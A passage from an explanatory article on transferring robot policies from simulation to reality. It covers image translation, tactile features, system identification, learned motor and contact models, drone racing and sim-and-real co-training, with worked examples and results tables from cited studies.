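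A point cloud stores the same distances as a depth image, but as a set of points in space. The points stay in place when the camera moves, provided the engineers know where the camera is. If the camera shifts by two centimetres and nobody updates the software, every point shifts too. *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in simulated tasks for DEX-X, a system for teaching a robot hand from videos of people. Policies using point clouds placed the object within three centimetres of the target in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with 32 per cent for policies using depth images. However, software usually keeps a limited number of points, so a thin wire or the edge of a sheet of paper can disappear.

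Another option is to pass the image through a network already trained on many real images and give the policy that network's output. Aljalbout and colleagues list these pretrained features, and the positions of a few key points on an object, among the inputs that narrow the gap. Key points leave out the object's shape between them, which matters when a finger has to touch it there. Pretrained features keep more information but are not enough by themselves. π0 contains a pretrained vision network, yet without the mask it grasped only 22 per cent of the real retractors. Fine-tuning on simulated images may have weakened what the network had learned from real ones.

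### Translating between simulated and real images

Engineers can also make simulated and real images match by converting one kind into the other. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, converted real images into simulated ones. They rendered each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard style, and trained a network called RCAN to turn the randomized version into the plain one. Because RCAN had learned from such varied images, it could also convert real photographs. The grasping policy trained only on plain images, and on the real robot it received RCAN's output. It picked up 70 per cent of unfamiliar objects without any real training data, compared with 37 per cent for a policy trained directly on randomized images. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it picked up 91 per cent.

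RCAN has to run on the robot for every camera image, and the policy receives only what the plain style includes. James and colleagues gave the tray, the arm and the background uniform colours but kept the objects' textures, in case a later task required the robot to tell the objects apart.

In *RL-CycleGAN*, Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) instead made the simulated training images look real. They started with a policy that grasped 95 per cent of objects in simulation and 21 per cent in reality. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network tries to tell them from real photographs. This training does not require the output to show the same scene as the input, and the generator sometimes added or deleted objects. A policy trained on such images may learn to grasp at empty space.

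A CycleGAN adds a second generator that has to turn the realistic image back into the original. This helps, but the first generator can still change the scene in a way that the second has learned to undo. Rao and colleagues therefore added the task itself as a constraint. A grasping network estimates *q*, the expected future reward of a given action in a given image. For the same action, let $q$, $q'$ and $q''$ be its estimates for the simulated image, the realistic version and the version translated back. Training reduces

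$$(q-q')^2 + (q-q'')^2 + (q'-q'')^2,$$

with a matching term for images that start out real. If the generator deletes the object under the gripper, the expected reward of closing the gripper falls and the penalty rises. A change of wallpaper costs nothing.

| Training images | Real grasps that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 21% |
| Simulated, with random appearance | 37% |
| Translated by a plain GAN | 29% |
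| Translated by a CycleGAN | 61% |
| Translated by RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

The translators in this table learned from 580,000 real grasp attempts, while RCAN reached the same 70 per cent without any. Rao's method did much better when the policy also trained on the real attempts, but that is a different technique.

Large video models now translate simulated images into realistic ones. They learned what the world looks like before roboticists adapted them, and engineers use signals from the simulator to specify what they must not change. For warehouse robots, *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) gave NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer 2.5 a map of which object each pixel belongs to, a fainter outline drawing and a very faint blurred copy of the original frame. The model filled in the rest and returned one realistic frame for each simulated one, so the recorded actions still matched the images.

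RoboRender steers its model with depth, a text description and the simulated picture of the robot. Over eight real tasks with ten attempts each, π0.5 succeeded in 71 per cent after training on the translated videos, 20 per cent on images with random textures and lighting, and 10 per cent on raw simulated images. The comparison favours translation somewhat, because only the translated videos had stray objects added. When the researchers cleared the stray objects from the real table in four of the tasks, the success rates were 80, 70 and 48 per cent, in the same order. A network that Tobin and colleagues trained in 2017 to locate objects also lost accuracy on cluttered tables when its training images had no stray objects. The tasks of opening a fridge or drawer are stronger evidence for translation, because the handle looked much like the door and only the policy trained on translated videos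 ever succeeded.

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the images more cleanly. The team trained π0.5 on 50 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting a can on a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. Trained on the raw simulated images, π0.5 succeeded in 27.8 per cent of 90 real trials. Success rose to 60.0 per cent when a video model translated the images while keeping the movements the same, close to the 62.2 per cent achieved with 50 real human demonstrations per task. Most of the loss on these tasks therefore came from appearance, not contact physics. Without DemoFoundry's extra training, the same video model gave 44.4 per cent. That training used 1,884 real clips that software agents had rebuilt in a simulator, which gave the model correct answers to learn from that Rao's generators lacked.

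Translated videos can still drift over a long recording, and the same object can look inconsistent across camera views. When the simulator supplies only depth, colour has to come from the text prompt, so a green marker may not appear in the video if the prompt doesn't mention it. Translation also leaves the simulated motion unchanged, including any errors. Huang and colleagues say their method is therefore still limited by the simulator's physics, especially for soft objects.

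Most of these systems translate finished recordings, which is enough for imitation learning, but reinforcement learning needs each new image before the policy can act again. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer, which generates short chunks of video in four refinement steps, fast enough to translate while the simulation runs. Like RCAN, the generative model in *D3P* (2025) works in the other direction, converting a real robot's camera images into the simulator's style. It was trained on pairs of simulated images.

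### Touch, reduced to a point and a force

OpenAI's team left the fingertip sensors out of its block-turning policy in 2018 because it could not simulate them well. Touch sensors have a soft surface, and their readings depend on how it deforms. Some contain a camera that films a gel pad from the inside. Others have a grid of small force sensors under silicone, which spreads the pressure of one contact over many of them. A rigid-body simulator calculates a force at a contact point and does not model the silicone. Simulating the gel in detail is possible, but according to Zhao and colleagues, it is too slow for the amount of practice reinforcement learning needs. Researchers instead place a dense grid of virtual sensing points on the simulated fingers and calculate each point's distance to the object. This is fast, but the distances do not measure how hard the object drags sideways on the skin.

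Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, convert the real readings into something a rigid-body simulator already calculates. The centre of pressure of a fingertip consists of one contact location and one force. If sensing point *i* lies at position $p_i$ and measures a force $f_i$, the location is the average position weighted by force:

$$p_{\text{cop}} = \frac{\sum_i \|f_i\|\,p_i}{\sum_i \|f_i\|}$$

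To estimate the force, the software uses a simple model that predicts what every sensing point would read if a given force pressed at the contact location, with the effect fading with distance through the silicone. It then picks the force that best fits the actual readings.

Reducing touch readings to a centre of pressure discards the pattern of contact. If three sensing points in a row read 1, 2 and 1 newtons, the centre is at the middle point. Readings of 2, 0 and 2 newtons give the same centre, even though nothing is touching the middle point. A robot hand would need to tell these patterns apart to feel an edge or a groove.

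Pan and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-joint hand that worked without cameras. It had to insert pegs of six shapes into matching holes, with ten attempts per shape, and to keep a ball on a plate that rested on its fingertips:

| Touch input | Pegs inserted | Average time before the ball fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 1.4 s |
| Contact or no contact | 53% | 2.0 s |
| Raw sensor readings | 48% | 1.5 s |
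| Contact location only | 50% | 1.6 s |
| Force only | 67% | 4.5 s |
| Centre of pressure (both) | 78% | 4.6 s |
| Human hand | 100% | 9.4 s |

The raw readings contain the most information but were hardly better than no touch at all, probably because the simulated versions were wrong in too many details. For balancing the ball, using location as well as force added almost nothing.

Even for this signal, the simulator's estimates of sideways force were unreliable, so Pan and colleagues used only the force pressing straight into the fingertip. Leaving out sideways force is a serious loss for any task in which an object might slip. In the earlier bottle example, the fingers press equally hard whether the bottle stays put or slides, and only the sideways force differs.

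How much touch detail a policy needs depends on the task and on its other senses. DEX-X's policies, which also see a point cloud, did about equally well in simulation whether touch was given as contact or no contact, a single force value per fingertip, or full three-dimensional forces. With the single value, the real hand picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 without touch and 14 without vision. It succeeded in only 16 of 30 attempts at wiping a table with a squeegee, which requires a firm grip while the tool drags across the surface. DEX-X suggests that sensors with finer detail could help but does not test this.

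## Correcting the simulator with real measurements

Randomization trains a policy across a range of simulated worlds wide enough to include the real one, so that the policy can cope with the simulator's errors. System identification reduces the errors themselves. Engineers record how the real robot moves and adjust the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way.

In the sliding-block example, a policy that must fix its release speed in advance misses the mark by up to 11 centimetres when trained on friction values from 0.4 to 0.6. If engineers first slide the real block a few times and find that friction lies between 0.39 and 0.41, a policy trained at 0.40 misses by at most 1.3 centimetres, still without feedback. Measurement always leaves some uncertainty, so most projects identify what they can and randomize the rest.

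### Two explanations for one push

Engineers send the robot a series of commands and record its motion. They then run the same commands in the simulator from the same starting state, and an algorithm looks for the settings *z* that make the two motions agree:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_i \big\| s_i^{\text{real}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}(z) \big\|^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the robot's state at step *i*. The simplest search tries many settings and keeps the best. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) instead uses a simulator that also computes how a small change in each setting would alter the motion. The algorithm uses this information to adjust each setting in the right direction.

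A simulator can closely match a real measurement even when its settings are wrong. A block that accelerates at 5.1 metres per second squared under a push of 10 newtons could have a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.5, or a mass of 0.9 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.61. Measuring the acceleration under a harder push would distinguish the two.

Recording how the block slows down after the hand lets go would also settle the matter, because the mass no longer plays a part. Statisticians measure how much a recording reveals with the Fisher information matrix, which adds up how strongly each recorded moment depends on each parameter. For the block, $I_{mm}$ is the sum of the squared effects of mass, $I_{\mu\mu}$ the same for friction, and $I_{m\mu}$ the sum of their products. What the recording reveals about mass when friction is also unknown is the Schur complement,

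$$I_{mm} - \frac{I_{m\mu}^2}{I_{\mu\mu}}.$$

One measurement during the 10-newton push gives $I_{mm} = 100$, $I_{m\mu} = 98.1$ and $I_{\mu\mu} = 96.2$, leaving out the sensor noise, which scales all three equally. When the friction is unknown, the information about the mass is $I_{mm} - I_{m\mu}^2/I_{\mu\mu}$, which is zero here, so one cannot determine the mass from the push alone. One measurement of the sliding block adds another 96.2 to $I_{\mu\mu}$ and leaves the other two unchanged. The information about the mass rises to 50, half of what it would be if the engineers already knew the friction.

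*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) uses a score of this kind to train a policy that moves the robot informatively. Each stretch of the resulting motion exposes a few parameters. In simulated tests on a simple linear system, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, the method reduced the error in the estimated parameters by 39.6 per cent on average, compared with the best earlier method for choosing informative motions. The researchers also tried it on a real humanoid, the K1.

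### Measuring and retraining in rounds

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, combined identification with randomization in an algorithm called SimOpt. Instead of one best setting, SimOpt keeps a probability distribution over settings, with a mean and a spread for each, and corrects the distribution in rounds:

1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
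2. Run the policy three times on the real robot and record the joint angles and the position of the object.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different settings, and score each by how far its recording differs from the real ones.
4. Move the distribution towards the settings with the smallest differences, and start again.

Write $p_{\phi_i}$ for the distribution in round *i*, $\tau$ for a recording and *D* for the difference between two recordings. Step 4 solves

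$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\big[D(\tau_{\xi}, \tau_{\text{real}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\big) \le \epsilon.$$

The constraint limits how much the distribution can change in one round. The policy has trained only on the old distribution, and in a very different simulator it might behave so oddly that its recordings would be of little use for judging the settings.

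One of the two real tasks was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. The first policy missed the hole. After one round of corrections, the peg came close but at the wrong angle. After two rounds, which used six real attempts in total, it went in on 18 of 20 trials. The other task was to open a drawer. At first the robot pushed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced its gripper open. After one round of corrections, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

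SimOpt cannot always separate the causes of a motion. In the peg task, its estimates of joint compliance and joint damping became correlated, because an increase in one can offset an increase in the other. This does less harm than it would if SimOpt produced a single estimate, because the policy trains on the plausible combinations of the two.

Chebotar and colleagues also compared SimOpt with wide randomization, though only in simulation. When they varied the cabinet's position with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it reached the handle but never pulled the drawer open. SimOpt started from the narrow distribution and took three rounds to find a cabinet 15 centimetres from its expected position, and five to find one 22 centimetres away.

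SimOpt runs the policy in simulation instead of replaying the robot's recorded commands. Replaying them exactly would require setting the simulator to the real state at every moment, and nobody could measure how the rope was bent. Running the policy also reveals errors in things the recording leaves out. In a simulated test, the team removed the cabinet's sideways position from the comparison. The policy still steered the arm towards the cabinet, so a cabinet in the wrong place produced the wrong joint angles.

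### A network in place of the motor equations

Adjusting a simulator's settings works only if some combination of them makes it behave like the robot. If the physics equations leave out an effect, engineers can model it with a neural network or another function fitted to real data.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used real measurements to correct the simulated motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each of its 12 joints has a spring between motor and leg, and commands pass through several layers of software, each with its own delay. An earlier set of equations for these joints had nearly a hundred parameters. The researchers kept ordinary rigid-body physics for the legs and body, and trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque. Its inputs were the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and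 actual position, both at the current moment and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier.

To collect training data, the researchers had the real robot move its feet up and down in waves of different sizes and speeds while they pushed it. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. On data held back from training, the network's torque predictions were off by an average of 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model, which assumes the motor delivers any requested torque instantly.

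The team trained two policies for comparison, one with the ideal motor and one with the equations, which they had tuned for more than a week. Both policies made the real robot's limbs shake violently, and it fell before completing a step. With the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2 on the same robot. It also got up from nine fallen positions, including one that was almost upside down.

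The researchers still randomized what they had not measured well. Cables and electronics missing from the design files could make the estimated masses wrong by up to 20 per cent, so they trained the policies on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and centres of mass. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the team fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer. So an approximate motor model was good enough, although simulating the motor as ideal had not worked.

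### Fifty seconds of racing

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying slower.

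The team first trained Swift's policy for 50 minutes in simulation, without randomized physics. The drone then flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system (fixed cameras that track markers) recorded its precise position. The team used these flights to fit two corrections to the simulator, then trained the policy further in it.

The first correction adjusted the drone's simulated motion. For any state and thrust, the software found the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones, averaged the acceleration the simulator had failed to predict in them, and added that average to the simulator's value. The second correction modeled errors in the drone's estimate of its position. Fast flight blurs the camera image, and the estimate drifts. These errors varied from flight to flight, so the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical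 model that can generate many plausible error curves, and trained the policy further with a variety of them.

More real data went into the simulator than those 50 seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues had also fitted its aerodynamics to flights on the race track and its battery and motor models to logs from the aircraft. The simulator predicted individual motor commands to within one per cent before either correction.

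The team tested the corrections in simulation, under simple or realistic aerodynamics and with exact or noisy position estimates. They compared Swift with a policy trained without real data, a policy trained with randomization, and a conventional controller that followed the fastest path computed in advance. With simple aerodynamics and exact positions, all four finished and the conventional controller was fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy positions, only Swift completed a lap. When the team also gave the other three the model of position errors, they got further round the course, but only Swift finished reliably.

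These tests favour Swift because the noisy position estimates came from the same model it had trained on. They show that a good model of the errors makes a large difference, but they don't show how accurate that model was. The races are better evidence of its accuracy, though nobody raced an uncorrected policy against the champions.

### Changing the commands

ANYmal can measure the torque at its joints, but many robots cannot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, developed a correction for the Unitree G1 humanoid that needs no torque readings. They left the physics engine alone and changed the commands it received:

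$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here $f^{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator, $a_t$ the policy's command, and $\pi^{\Delta}$ a network that adds a correction to it.

A first policy learns in simulation to copy human movements, then performs them on the real robot while motion capture records its path. The team replays the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot drifts from that path, and uses reinforcement learning to train a correction, $\pi^{\Delta}$, that keeps the simulated robot on it. They then freeze $\pi^{\Delta}$ and continue training the first policy in the corrected simulator.

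Suppose the real ankle moves only 90 per cent as far as commanded, while the simulated one moves the full distance. The network learns to reduce each simulated command by a tenth, so the policy learns to command about 11 per cent more movement than it needs. Engineers leave the correction out on the robot because the real ankle already falls short by a tenth.

Gao and colleagues compared their method with others by using a second simulator, IsaacSim, in place of the real world. They replayed its recordings in the training simulator and measured how far the body's parts ended up from where they should have been:

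| Correction | Error after 0.25 s | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| System identification | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Network that corrects the predicted state | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Network that corrects the command (ASAP) | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

Identification adjusted the torso's mass and centre of mass and how strongly each joint follows its command, but no combination of these adjustments removed much of the error. The team also retrained the policies in the corrected simulators and tested them in a third simulator, Genesis, which stood in for the real world. On easy movements, identification and ASAP did about equally well, with errors of 127 and 125 millimetres, compared with 140 without correction. On hard movements, identification increased the error from 175 millimetres to 186, while ASAP reduced it to 129.

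On the real G1, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy. The average error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a celebration copied from the basketball player LeBron James, which was not used to train the correction. They estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded movements. The motors overheated during recording and two robots broke, so the team recorded 100 movements and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a mechanical linkage that is hard to model.

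### Copying a whole scene

The methods so far correct the robot's own behaviour or a few properties of an object. Engineers can also rebuild a particular kitchen counter or workbench in a simulator, train a policy there and then use it in the real place, an approach called real-to-sim-to-real. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) presents one such system, RialTo, which copies the scene and a policy into simulation, then trains the policy with disturbances and with objects in different positions. The researchers tested it on eight tasks, with at least ten real attempts per result. They compared it with methods including policies that imitated 15 or 50 real demonstrations and a version trained on simulated objects not taken from the scene.

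A policy trained in a copy of one real kitchen doesn't have to handle every possible kitchen, but somebody has to make a new copy for the next one. Companies are trying to make this copying easier. World Labs (2026), which builds AI systems that generate three-dimensional worlds, acquired the robotics company SceniX in July. A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) described how the combined system reconstructs one real task and then varies its lighting, clutter, physics and camera positions thousands of times. According to the company, robots learned complex manipulation tasks this way "with zero real-world training data" and ran for hours in real settings.

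These are the company's own claims. The policy may train on no real data, but the simulator is built from recordings of the real robot, the objects and people demonstrating the task. World Labs also says this is the first time policies trained entirely in simulation have transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks. Separate projects had already achieved direct transfer from simulation for legged robots, robot hands and assembly, so the novelty would have to be that one system covers many cases.

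As evidence for its reconstructions, World Labs shows two robot arms packing a box while a simulated pair carries out the same commands, with closely matching results. This is the replay test from system identification, and a simulator can pass it with the wrong physical parameters. For example, the simulated block with the wrong mass and friction matched the real one perfectly until somebody pushed it harder.

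### When the recording is wrong

Every method here assumes the recordings are accurate. Suppose a sensor reads half a newton too high, so that a 10-newton push on the one-kilogram block is recorded as 10.5. The block still accelerates at 5.1 metres per second squared, so identification gives a friction coefficient of 0.55 instead of 0.5. A policy trained with this value releases the block too fast, and it stops 5 centimetres past the mark. More pushes would give the same wrong coefficient. Recording how the block slows down after release would expose the error, because that calculation doesn't use the push force and gives the correct value of 0.5.

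Errors in tracking an object's position cause the same problem. In the DeXtreme team's recordings of a robot hand, for example, the cameras misjudged where the cube was. Fitting the simulator's contact physics to those recordings would have built the cameras' error into the physics. Motion capture is accurate enough to avoid most of these errors, but Gao and colleagues point out that few places outside a laboratory have it.

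Even a correct measurement goes out of date. Aljalbout and colleagues note that parts wear, temperatures change and a battery's voltage varies with its age. Swift's simulator computes battery voltage from the power the drone draws, but simulators rarely include a battery.

### Leaving the recorded motions

A learned correction is reliable only for situations like those in its data. When Hwangbo and colleagues tested their motor network on motions of the trained policies, instead of the foot movements it had learned from, its average error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres. The new motions were harder to predict in general, and the network still did better than the ideal motor model, whose error rose from 3.55 to 5.74. Swift's lookup is less robust to new situations because it always returns the five nearest recorded moments, even when none is close. Its corrections apply to only one track,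 and a change in lighting can make its vision system fail.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* gives this as a reason to prefer physical parameters. Engineers can also check these parameters against the actual motor. A friction coefficient measured at one speed is still informative at another. But this advantage depends on having the right equations, and more than a week of tuning did not produce a usable model of ANYmal's joints.

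ASAP's result on the LeBron James movement suggests that a correction can work on movements outside its training data if it captures a property of the robot itself. The error fell by 30 per cent on this unfamiliar movement and by 18 per cent on the kick, and the robot's ankle linkage is the same in both.

Engineers can also take new real measurements after the policy changes, as SimOpt does in every round. How much this helps depends on how much the new policy differs from the old one. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their correction with data from flights by the corrected Swift, and the simulated lap time changed by only 0.02 seconds.

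### Contact

Contact is the hardest part of a simulator to correct. The ankle's error varies fairly smoothly with the command, so a hundred recordings can describe it, but contact forces change abruptly. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting a few parameters cannot correct simulated manipulation, because the errors depend on the exact state and some come from the simulator's time steps.

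Kim and colleagues, whose robot drops a block through a square hole, fit the simulated contact surfaces to a recorded demonstration. They replace each object with a cluster of small spheres and adjust the spheres' positions, masses and friction until replaying the demonstration in simulation moves the object as it moved in the camera footage. To save computing time, the simulator then calculates contact forces only for the spheres that touched something in the demonstration. The robot loses reward for running into the other spheres, but they exert no force, so the simulator is accurate only for the contacts in that one demonstration.

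Jing and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how an object will move in a robot hand. It receives the object's shape, the recent positions of the object and the fingers, the commands, and whether any fingertip is touching the object. The network first predicts when the hand will be in contact, then uses that to predict the object's motion. It learned from 8,000 simulated attempts with a mustard bottle and 15,000 with 40 household objects. The team then trained it further on a smaller set of real attempts, in which force sensors on the fingertips registered contact above 0.3 newtons.

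"Task success" in the results table is the percentage of predictions that ended within 5 centimetres of where the real object ended up. For a single object, the network trained on both kinds of data got 73.7 per cent right, compared with 52.6 per cent for one trained only on real data. For several objects, the figures were 64.7 and 47.1 per cent. These percentages match 14 and 10 correct predictions out of 19, and 11 and 8 out of 17, so each difference may reflect only three or four recordings.

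Adding simulated data improved the predictions more than adding the contact signal did. On a separate score out of 100 for how closely the predicted path follows the real one, a network trained on simulated and real data with the contact signal reached 88.2 for a single object. Without the signal it reached 82.5, and training on real data alone, with the signal, gave 81.3. For several objects, the signal raised the score from 75.8 to 79.1.

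A yes-or-no contact signal does not capture how hard a finger presses or which way the object is slipping. The camera system that measures the real object positions loses accuracy when the hand hides the object, so the network can learn the tracking errors along with the physics. The network predicts well over short periods, but its errors build up over long ones, fastest when the fingers keep making and breaking contact.

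## Training on simulated and real data together

In co-training, engineers train the policy directly on real recordings alongside simulated data, instead of using the recordings only to correct the simulator. The simulator can then be less accurate than zero-shot transfer requires, because the policy also learns from examples of the real machine.

Most co-training uses imitation learning. People or software demonstrate a task, and the policy learns to predict the demonstrated action from what the robot senses. A loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is the average loss on simulated demonstrations and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ the average loss on real ones, training reduces

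$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

The software draws each training example from the simulated set with probability $\alpha$. If a team pools 20 real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones, only 2 per cent of the examples are real. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises that share to half, but each real demonstration then comes up 50 times as often as each simulated one, and the network may memorize the real ones.

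Fine-tuning trains a policy in simulation first and then on real data alone, so the policy can lose some of what it learned in simulation. Co-training keeps simulated examples in the mixture until the end of training.

Simulated demonstrations can cover positions, shapes and colours that nobody demonstrated on the real robot, and they can include mistakes. For *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), Kripner and Straka wrote a program that demonstrates moving a chess king between two named squares with a small robot arm. The program sometimes misses the king, reopens the gripper and tries again. With reinforcement learning, the policy can also learn from its own mistakes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) added reinforcement learning in simulation to ordinary co-training and raised the success rate of a real peg insertion from 32.5 to 42.5 per cent. The real demonstrations adapt the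 policy to the robot's actual camera images and physics.

### Sinks, cabinets and cups

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on six tasks in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*. They recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm in a kitchen and 20 per task for a humanoid at a table, then added two kinds of simulated data. "Digital cousins" are scenes built for the task, with the same robot, goal and kinds of object as the real setup, but no exact copies. "Prior" data came from simulated kitchens and tables that existed before the team chose its tasks. In both cases, software turned a few human demonstrations into thousands by cutting them into pieces and fitting the pieces to new object positions.

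| Task | Real data only | With digital cousins | With prior data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid: milk to a shelf | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pour out a ball | 65% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
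| Average of the six | 45.3% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% |

The paper prints slightly different averages for the two middle columns, 81.1 and 76.8 per cent, which do not follow from the task results.

Simulated data raised the average success rate by 38 percentage points, or by about 27 if the cabinet door task is left out. When the team doubled the real demonstrations for that task to 100, the success rate of the policy trained on real data alone rose from 10 to 80 per cent.

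The kitchen results also provide little evidence about whether simulation saves labour. People recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator for each kitchen task, twice as many as on the real arm. For the humanoid, they recorded 10 per task in the simulator, half as many as on the real robot.

The benefit of variety was clearest with unfamiliar objects. All the real demonstrations for the cup task used one red cup, while the simulated cups had many colours. On other cups and new objects, the humanoid succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts after training on real data alone and in 80 per cent after co-training. In another test, the real demonstrations had the cup only near the edges of the work area. With the cup in the middle, co-training raised success from 43 to 100 per cent.

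The proportion of simulated data needed tuning. The cup policy did best, succeeding 95 per cent of the time, when 99 per cent of its training samples were simulated. When Maddukuri and colleagues raised that share to 99.5 and 99.9 per cent, success fell to as low as 60 per cent, slightly below the result for real data alone. At 99.9 per cent, the policy trains on each real demonstration only a twentieth as often as on each simulated one.

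Matching the simulated camera to the real one also raised the cup policy's success rate from 70 to 95 per cent. The simulator's default view was about 36 centimetres and 60 degrees away from the real camera. Tuning the simulated physics to the real robot made no difference on this task.

### Pushing a T-shaped block

Physics mattered more in a task without a grasp. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, had a robot arm push a T-shaped block across a table with a rod until it reached a target position and angle. A person demonstrated the task on the real arm, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations. Each policy then had 20 real trials:

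| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mixture with simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |

The right-hand column is slightly inflated because it shows the best of several mixtures. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone.

The best mixture depends on how much real data there is. A network easily memorizes ten real demonstrations, and adding simulated examples prevents this. With more real data, memorizing does less harm, and Wei and colleagues advise using a larger share of real examples. The best ratio also varies by task. Some of their well-performing pushing policies, trained with 50 real demonstrations, drew 75 per cent of their examples from the real set, while Maddukuri's cup policy did best with 1 per cent. Real examples may be more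 valuable for pushing because it depends on friction throughout.

To test whether the benefit of adding simulated data levels off, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator, with different physics and lighting, in place of the real world. This let them run 200 trials per policy and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. Success rates rose as they added these demonstrations and then flattened, and only more demonstrations from the second simulator raised the plateau. Their explanation is that simulated examples help mainly in situations the real ones missed, so they add little once those gaps are filled.

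They also fitted a formula to the policies' errors in predicting actions. With $S$ simulated demonstrations and $R$ from the stand-in world,

$$\text{error} \propto S^{-0.285}\,R^{-0.587}.$$

Doubling the simulated demonstrations reduces the prediction error by about 18 per cent, and doubling the real ones reduces it by about 33 per cent. Quadrupling the simulated data therefore helps roughly as much as doubling the real data. This is only a rough guide, because prediction error is a poor indicator of success. Kripner and Straka measured almost the same error, 22 to 24 millimetres, for five simulated chess policies trained on different amounts of data, but the policies' success rates ranged from 8 to 48 per cent.

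Wei and colleagues also found that policies trained on simulated and real data together did better than those trained on simulated data first and real data afterwards. Fine-tuning a co-trained policy on real data did not consistently improve it.

### Two answers to one question

If the simulator's physics are wrong, simulated and real demonstrations show different actions for the same situation. In the sliding-block example, demonstrations release the block at 2.21 metres per second in a simulator with friction 0.5, and at 1.98 on the real table, where friction is 0.4. A policy that cannot tell simulated images from real ones is trained on both speeds for the same situation. If it averages them, it releases the block at about 2.1 metres per second, and on the real table the block stops 6 centimetres past the mark.

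In simulated tests, Wei and colleagues found that making the two worlds' images look identical lowered the success rate when their physics differed. Giving the policy a label for which world it was in brought the rate back up. When the physics matched, identical images helped. More realistic simulated images therefore don't always improve co-training, although they clearly help policies that train on simulated images alone.

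Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, worked out how a policy combines the two answers. They studied diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it in steps. The best such policy blends what it would do from each set of demonstrations alone, and the real set has the weight

$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{real}}}{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{sim}}}.$$

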